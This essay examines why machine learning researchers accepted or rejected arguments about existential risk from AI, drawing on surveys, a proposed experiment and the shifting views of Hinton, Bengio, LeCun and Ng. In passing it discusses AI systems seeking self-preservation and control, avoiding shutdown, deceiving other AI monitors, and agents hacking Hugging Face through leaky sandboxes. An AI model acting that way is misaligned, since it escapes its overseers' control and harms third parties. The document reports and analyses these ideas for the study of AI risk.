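Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano had all co-written "Concrete Problems". Carlsmith is a philosopher, and he and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material.

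That fits only the top and bottom of the table. Gates came second without being a machine learning researcher, and Christiano, who was one, came sixth. Gates's talk was about interviews with people much like the audience, so it may have seemed relevant whoever gave it. Russell's comment, on which the 2016 survey had based its questions about risk, finished in the middle despite his reputation.

In the written comments, people repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers, which is an objection to credentials, and asked for empirical evidence, which is an objection to substance. They also disliked philosophical approaches, which is mostly an objection to style. Some disliked an emphasis on fear or existential risk and wanted the material to be "realistic" instead of "speculative". They might have been objecting to an unlikely claim or to an alarming way of putting it. Readers may also be more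 likely to call a paragraph speculative if a philosopher wrote it than if a famous engineer did.

Gates and Burns showed researchers the authors' names, so the study could not measure how much the names mattered. The items also differed in content. A comment under the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly explain AI risk, and that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. His main theme was that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. The two items that argued most directly for existential risk, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, came last. Researchers may have disliked the writing or disagreed with the arguments. The talk by Gates is a partial exception, since it discussed the risk at length and researchers still liked it.

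The sample was also too small to separate most of the items. On the liking scale, Steinhardt's average was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from one random sample to another. For the difference between the two averages, it is

√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

The difference of 0.3 is therefore about one standard error. A commenter calculated that if researchers in general liked the two items equally, a gap at least this large would still appear about 29 per cent of the time. With the same spread of ratings, a gap of 0.3 would need about 100 readers to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the same people rated both items, a comparison of each person's two scores might be somewhat more sensitive. Carlsmith's last place is probably more reliable than the order near the top,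 because he came last or joint last on all three scales.

Everyone also went through the material in the same order, so earlier items could have affected how people judged later ones. Nobody measured whether the readers did anything afterwards. Another commenter complained that the study seemed to presuppose that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. That is a fair criticism of using the study to explain scepticism, because a study designed to find the most appealing introduction will produce one even if every reader stays away because they think the conclusion is false.

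### Changing minds in conversation

Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. Gates recruited 92 of them from lists of people who had submitted papers to major machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Gates asked them what they thought of two arguments. One was that a highly intelligent system would not optimise exactly what its designers intended. The other was that it would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

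The researchers were split on both arguments. In private conversations long enough for a proper answer, those who disagreed mostly raised technical objections rather than complaining about philosophers. They expected ordinary research to solve the problem, or testing to catch it before anyone released a system. Some thought designers would simply choose a better objective, much as LeCun had argued.

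Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. If half of a group of researchers can change their views after one conversation, many of them had probably not thought the arguments through. Gates also came from outside machine learning, so at least some researchers were willing to listen to an outsider. But these were self-reports to the interviewer, and there was no comparison group. A lasting effect could also include finding better reasons to disagree.

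The gap between 51 and 15 per cent is a reason not to treat a change of mind as engagement. Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more or to have a more specific research question or incentive. The share interested among all the researchers was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Some of those who were not interested wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Six years after "Concrete Problems", researchers were still asking for some of the things it had tried to supply.

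### How familiar sceptics were with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used 42 of Gates's interview transcripts to write statements for a survey of 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics and a tenth were AI safety researchers. Field asked whether they knew certain terms, then how much they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

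"Instrumental convergence" is the standard name for the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. Only 21 per cent of respondents to Field's survey knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people had overstated catastrophic risks. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

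The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. A good part of the correlation may come from including the safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than everyone else. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

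Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. Researchers specialise, so a gap in someone's knowledge need not be a sign of contempt. In the survey, 41 per cent knew at most the name of Markov random fields, an established machine learning tool.

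Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then answered the questions about risk again. The texts were an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their beliefs. Answers after Aschenbrenner's forecast were similar to those after the WIRED article.

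This is mild evidence against the idea that a better messenger would have won researchers over quickly. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. A short excerpt may also persuade less than a conversation in which someone answers objections. The texts again differed in both author and argument, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

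Gates and Field both studied researchers after the 2014 to 2017 period. By 2022 language models could write fluent prose, and by the time of Field's survey several leaders of machine learning had publicly warned about extinction. Someone who called the argument speculative in 2022 therefore had different evidence to consider than someone who said so in 2015. The later studies can show that researchers sometimes react to a text's style and its author's background, and that many have never looked closely at the arguments. If so many were still unfamiliar with them after years of publicity, even more probably were in 2015. This unfamiliarity would help explain why so few engaged with the arguments, but not why they had never looked at them.

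### The experiment that would separate the two explanations

A proper test would give researchers the same text under different authors' names. Huber and colleagues did this in a finance experiment, using a paper that two people had written together. A well-known machine learning researcher and a philosopher could co-write an introduction to AI risk and agree to let the experimenters show each reader only one of their names.

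Half the copies under each name would end with a list of research problems that readers could start on, and half would not. If only the name affected readers' responses, that would support the explanation based on presentation. If only the list did, Ng's complaint about productive work would look like the more important obstacle. The experimenters should record what people do as well as what they think of the text, for instance whether they accept a workshop place or a small grant when offered one.

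The numbers needed are large but manageable. Suppose 10 per cent of readers accept the workshop place when they see the philosopher's name and 15 per cent when they see the machine learning researcher's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, the number of readers needed for each name is about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

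The experiment needs about 1,400 people in all. Their answers could also be used to measure the effect of the list of problems, if that effect does not depend much on the name. Gates and Burns had only 28 participants and Field had 111, but the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had responses from about twice as many researchers as the experiment needs.

If the experiment were run now, the participants would have used language models for years, and many of them would have entered the field after Bostrom spoke in Phoenix.

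## What changed researchers' minds, and what did not

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, four of the most famous deep learning researchers, have spoken publicly about AI for more than ten years. Hinton and Bengio came to regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while LeCun and Ng did not. All four saw respected researchers take up arguments about AI risk and saw AI become far more capable, so their histories give some idea of which change influenced each of them.

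### Bengio's explanation of his own change

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio tried to explain why he had paid so little attention to the danger. Human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he struggled to feel threatened. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing methods, which would make safety mechanisms hard to design in advance. Ng had given much the same reasons in 2015.

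His other explanation was that researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to think that it might be very destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is a motive for accepting whatever objection is available, whether about dates or about philosophers, rather than an objection itself.

In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Of the episodes in Bengio's story, this one comes closest to testing whether the messenger mattered, because Russell was a respected computer scientist and had a whole book to make his case. Bengio understood the arguments and thought they deserved attention, but expected them to matter only in the distant future. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and continued his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

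ChatGPT changed Yoshua Bengio's mind, though not immediately. He first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its performance impressed him more, and GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning. His own papers had argued that such reasoning needed ingredients that neural networks lacked, yet he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing and the training data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed a letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He gave a blunter warning in November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

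Russell's book may have mattered as well as the new evidence, because the overall risk is the chance that human-level AI arrives soon multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose that Bengio at first put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 5 per cent and the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and that the book raised the second figure to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but his 2023 estimate does imply at least a 90 per cent chance of arrival within 20 years. At 90 per cent, the overall risk would be 9 per cent with the book's effect and 0.9 per cent without it.

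| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Without the book | 5% × 1% = 0.05% | 90% × 1% = 0.9% |
| With the book | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 90% × 10% = 9% |

The book makes the perceived danger ten times larger in both columns, but the figure before ChatGPT is still small enough to ignore. Someone in this position would remember ChatGPT as the cause because it came last. Bengio's story therefore cannot show that a better presentation in 2015 would have failed to persuade researchers, especially those who already expected human-level AI within a few decades.

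### What Bengio left out

Bengio made other complaints in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, a Popular Science article from March 2015. He said people in his field were worried about "fear-mongering", which confused the public and might turn away investors and students. He also worried that researchers could become targets, because "there are crazy people out there who believe these claims". This is an objection to tone, since a technical paper would have had few of these effects.

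He did not mention any of this in the 2023 essay. Someone explaining a change of mind may remember the doubts that later evidence resolved but forget being annoyed. If other researchers remember the same way, their accounts will understate their objections to how the arguments were presented.

But the annoyance did not stop Bengio from signing the open letter of January 2015 or from accepting money for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years. Bengio and his co-investigators received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University received the rest. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio the full $400,000 a year that he had said he could use productively. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about his research plan, but it wanted his students to be free to explore their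 own ideas.

Bengio's essay does not mention this grant either. The grant fits his memory of being content for other people to study safety, but anyone who read only the essay would conclude that his engagement began in 2023. He had begun supervising safety work more than five years earlier, while he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. Apparently, he questioned the rest of his research only after he came to expect human-level AI sooner.

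Accepting a grant did not commit anyone to the argument. By 2023 Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and she called the conversation about existential risk "unhinged". She objected that people who treat extinction as an infinite loss cannot rationally discuss any other outcome. This is a good criticism of anyone who reasons that way, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss outweighs every ordinary harm, but it does not apply to someone who thinks the chance is a few per cent and the loss is very large but finite.

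### Conversations in Bengio's laboratory

David Krueger, one of Bengio's doctoral students, was worried about AI before he arrived in Montreal. Krueger (2023) recalled in *Facing ai extinction* that until deep learning took off in 2012, he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Hinton's online lectures then persuaded him that the new methods might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he went to Montreal hoping the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, and found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

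Krueger, whom Bengio supervised, commented in V_V's LessWrong thread about Bengio's January 2016 interview, probably later that year. He saw "significant progress" since Bengio's answers to Popular Science a year before. He had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and reported that "he has moved on this issue, as have Yann and Andrew".

This is stronger evidence than a memory from 2023, because Krueger was describing recent conversations and the grant later supported his claim about Bengio. His claim about the other two is weaker, because he did not explain how he knew and Ng was still talking about "evil AI killer robots" in 2017. Another commenter in the thread thought that LeCun and Bengio approved of work on long-term safety, but that Ng considered human-level AI ridiculously far away.

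The two interviews are also hard to compare. In 2015 the reporter asked Bengio whether AI research was inherently dangerous. In 2016 Knight asked whether it was "surely" still important to think about the consequences, which made it easy to agree. Even in 2015, according to Popular Science, Bengio answered Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons "without slamming the door on the future unknown".

If Bengio did change his mind during 2015, language models cannot have been the reason. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cannot have been either, since the interview appeared before both. The Puerto Rico meeting, the open letter and Musk's grants all came in 2015, and some of Krueger's conversations presumably did too. In the forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and credited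 that year's Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another replied that Krueger deserved a significant share of the credit and mentioned that he ran AI safety meetups at the laboratory, but neither commenter mentioned a new technical result.

Whether Krueger counts as a different messenger depends on what Bengio had objected to. Unlike Musk, whose remarks appeared in newspapers, Krueger worked on neural networks, spoke in private and could answer questions. But he was a doctoral student with little prestige, so his conversations with Bengio cannot have worked the way a celebrity endorsement does. They may have worked because Bengio heard the whole argument, though it was already in print. If so, the obstacle had been how the argument reached Bengio, and Krueger removed it by changing the presentation, even if he talked only about substance.

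Gates's interviews also seem to have influenced researchers, even though Gates came from outside machine learning. Perhaps an hour of unhurried conversation matters more than whether the interviewer works in the field.

Krueger also told the parliamentary committee that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. This sounds gloomier than his earlier comment about "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude. Both can be true, but by the time he testified he was a campaigner. He had initiated a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed.

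If he was right about the taboo, famous researchers are a poor guide to everyone else. Bengio could call the subject worth discussing without risking his job, but a student looking for a first position might not have felt so safe. Many people could then have kept quiet because they worried about what colleagues would think.

### Hinton agreed and carried on

Hinton had accepted much of the argument by 2015. Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom after both had spoken at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

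Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control such an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that biology lets a baby control its mother, but that otherwise less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton was discussing this in person with Bostrom, the argument's best-known advocate, and neither complained about his credentials nor disputed the danger. Yet apart from signing the open letter, he did not visibly engage with the problem for years. A date 55 years away probably made that easier, but he gave curiosity as his reason. A campaign to persuade researchers could have fully convinced Hinton in 2015 without changing his work.

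Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly, he said, because of his age. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but now saw AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". He had noticed that models with far fewer connections than a brain seemed to know a thousand times as much as a person. Copies of a model can also run on different machines and share whatever one of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly to everyone else.

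Hinton expected AI systems to discover that gaining control helps with almost any other goal, which was one of Bostrom's premises in 2014. The premise was old, but Hinton had changed his mind about how good digital systems already were, and therefore about how much time was left.

LeCun gave a similar explanation in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* (2023). He said Hinton had a higher opinion of language models than he did and was more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. Hinton's account is more credible because LeCun, who rejects his conclusion, also traces it to the evidence about language models. But Hinton's circumstances had also changed. At 75, he could give up his job more easily than most researchers could, and he was no longer choosing between warning people and making discoveries.

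### Ng's new reasons

LeCun and Ng remained unworried, but some of their reasons changed.

| | 2014 to 2017 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng on the danger | Hundreds of years away, or more | About a 1 in 10 million chance over a century |
| Ng on studying it | Does not know how to do it productively | Government agencies should estimate the odds |
| Ng on the worried | They spread hype about evil AI | Many have something to gain from fear |
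| LeCun on timing | Decades away | Language models will not get there |
| LeCun on machines' aims | Intelligence brings no survival instinct | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate |
| LeCun on speed | Progress will be gradual | Progress will be gradual |
| LeCun on the worried | Mostly not AI researchers | An "apocalyptic cult" |

In December 2023, Ng told senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he had spoken with many of the leading people who were worried about AI. He wrote "I just don't get it" about extinction, because he could see no plausible way for AI to cause it.

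He illustrated this with an estimate for the next 100 years. First, a leading AI system would have to go rogue and adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity, which he put at less than 0.1 per cent. Other AI systems would have to fail to notice or stop it, at less than 1 per cent. It would then have to gain the means to kill everyone, also at less than 1 per cent. Multiplied together, these give

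0.1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 10,000,000.

The method is sensible, and it makes Ng's disagreement with Bengio much more precise than the comparison with Mars did. But multiplying the figures is correct only if each is the chance of that step *given* the earlier ones. A system clever enough to fool other AI systems would probably also be better at manipulating people who control weapons, so the last two chances should rise together. Chances of 5, 20 and 20 per cent would give a risk of 1 in 500, which is 20,000 times higher. These alternative figures are invented, and Ng called his own assumptions debatable, though he still thought the risk "vanishingly small".

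In the same statement, Ng imagined someone asking an AI system to reduce carbon emissions and the system deciding to do it by killing people, which is an example of a misspecified objective. In 2015 he had talked about AI "turning evil", but by 2023 he was answering a version of the argument that its supporters would recognise. He had heard it from respected people and still rejected it, so neither the messengers nor the media's distortions seem to have been the main obstacle to persuading him by then.

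Ng replied to the carbon example that today's advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. This reply has the same weakness as Brooks's similar argument, because a machine may know what people want and still act otherwise. Ng also compared demanding proof that AI is safe to demanding proof that radio waves from Earth will not attract murderous aliens. Nobody can prove either, but the cases differ because companies are deliberately building AI.

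He no longer argued that the risks were too distant to worry about. He also partly answered his old complaint that no productive work could be done on them, by asking the government to fund agencies that would work out concrete scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate their probabilities. This would be a form of engagement with the risks, although he expected it to show which worries were unrealistic.

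Ng also became more critical of the people spreading fear about AI. He accepted that some of them were sincere, but he told the senators that large companies encouraged fear to win rules that would shut out competitors, that non-profits raised money to fight "phantoms", and that individuals earned speaking fees. He also complained that talk of extinction was discouraging students from entering AI, as Bengio had feared in 2015.

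In September 2026, Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry stoked them for publicity and to influence regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, traces that month's alarm to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Such an accusation would be an odd way for the employers to seek publicity, and Constantin's publication had attributed to imitation what Ng saw as a campaign. The AI companies might still use the alarm to their advantage, but that would not settle whether the researcher was right.

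### LeCun's old reasons and harsher language

LeCun told TIME that language models had surprised him too. He and Bengio had the same evidence, but LeCun thought the models were an "off-ramp" from the highway to human-level AI, so their success did not make him expect it sooner. Their disagreement was technical, and a better messenger could not have settled it.

The rest of his case barely changed. He told TIME that orangutans are clever but have no desire to dominate anyone, because they are not a social species. He also repeated his points about guardrails and jet airliners, and TIME's editor added that thousands of passengers had died while engineers made flying safe. The Korean report *AI ruling humanity is science fiction* (Park, 2026) describes LeCun in Seoul in October 2026, still comparing AI with jets and arguing that gradual progress rules out a sudden takeover. He also said that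 AI merely reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, since an AI system would need both to help design its successor.

A few weeks earlier LeCun had discussed real accidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. (In the article, "zero concerns" refers to these incidents. About extinction, he said he was not worried "at all".)

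This explanation creates a problem for LeCun's older argument. In 2016 he had dismissed a robot takeover partly because it would require many stupid mistakes at once. Now he was accusing leading laboratories of making basic security mistakes while building some of the most capable systems in the world. An agent that causes harm by doing exactly what someone asked also resembles Russell's King Midas example. The break-in was far from a takeover, and people could correct the mistakes afterwards, as LeCun had always expected. But his claim that engineers can prevent such accidents offers little reassurance when he thinks they are not doing so.

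In 2014 he had called the threat to humanity something "we have to take very seriously". Bengio has suggested that his views and LeCun's are still similar. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, he thinks they agree that the danger is possible but disagree about its timing and whether the industry can contain it. LeCun's "at all" suggests that Bengio overstates their agreement, although Bengio's account may describe LeCun's technical views better than LeCun's interviews do.

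LeCun became far harsher about the people who worry about AI risk. Besides the remark about a cult, he told Forlini that effective altruism was "super toxic" and that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was "deluded". At the VivaTech conference in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal and compared such restrictions to resistance to the printing press. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he believes fears of extinction are wrong and damaging teenagers' mental health.

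Objections to presentation therefore grew in both men's public remarks after respected researchers joined the other side. This does not show that presentation kept the two men away. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, and their warnings did not change his mind. When TIME asked about their disagreement, he gave technical reasons and did not question their competence. He could hardly have called either of them an outsider, so he concentrated his attacks on other people's motives and state of mind. Reporters also prefer quoting insults to quoting explanations of guardrails, which probably makes the growth in these objections look larger than it was. LeCun conceded to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

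Complaints about credentials persisted. In October 2026 Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley, called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in an interview with the newspaper Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Asked about the resignation at Anthropic, he replied that the worry was common among young people at AI companies but not among researchers. He said many of these young people came from philosophy or the humanities and had never built real products, a description that does not fit Hinton or Bengio.
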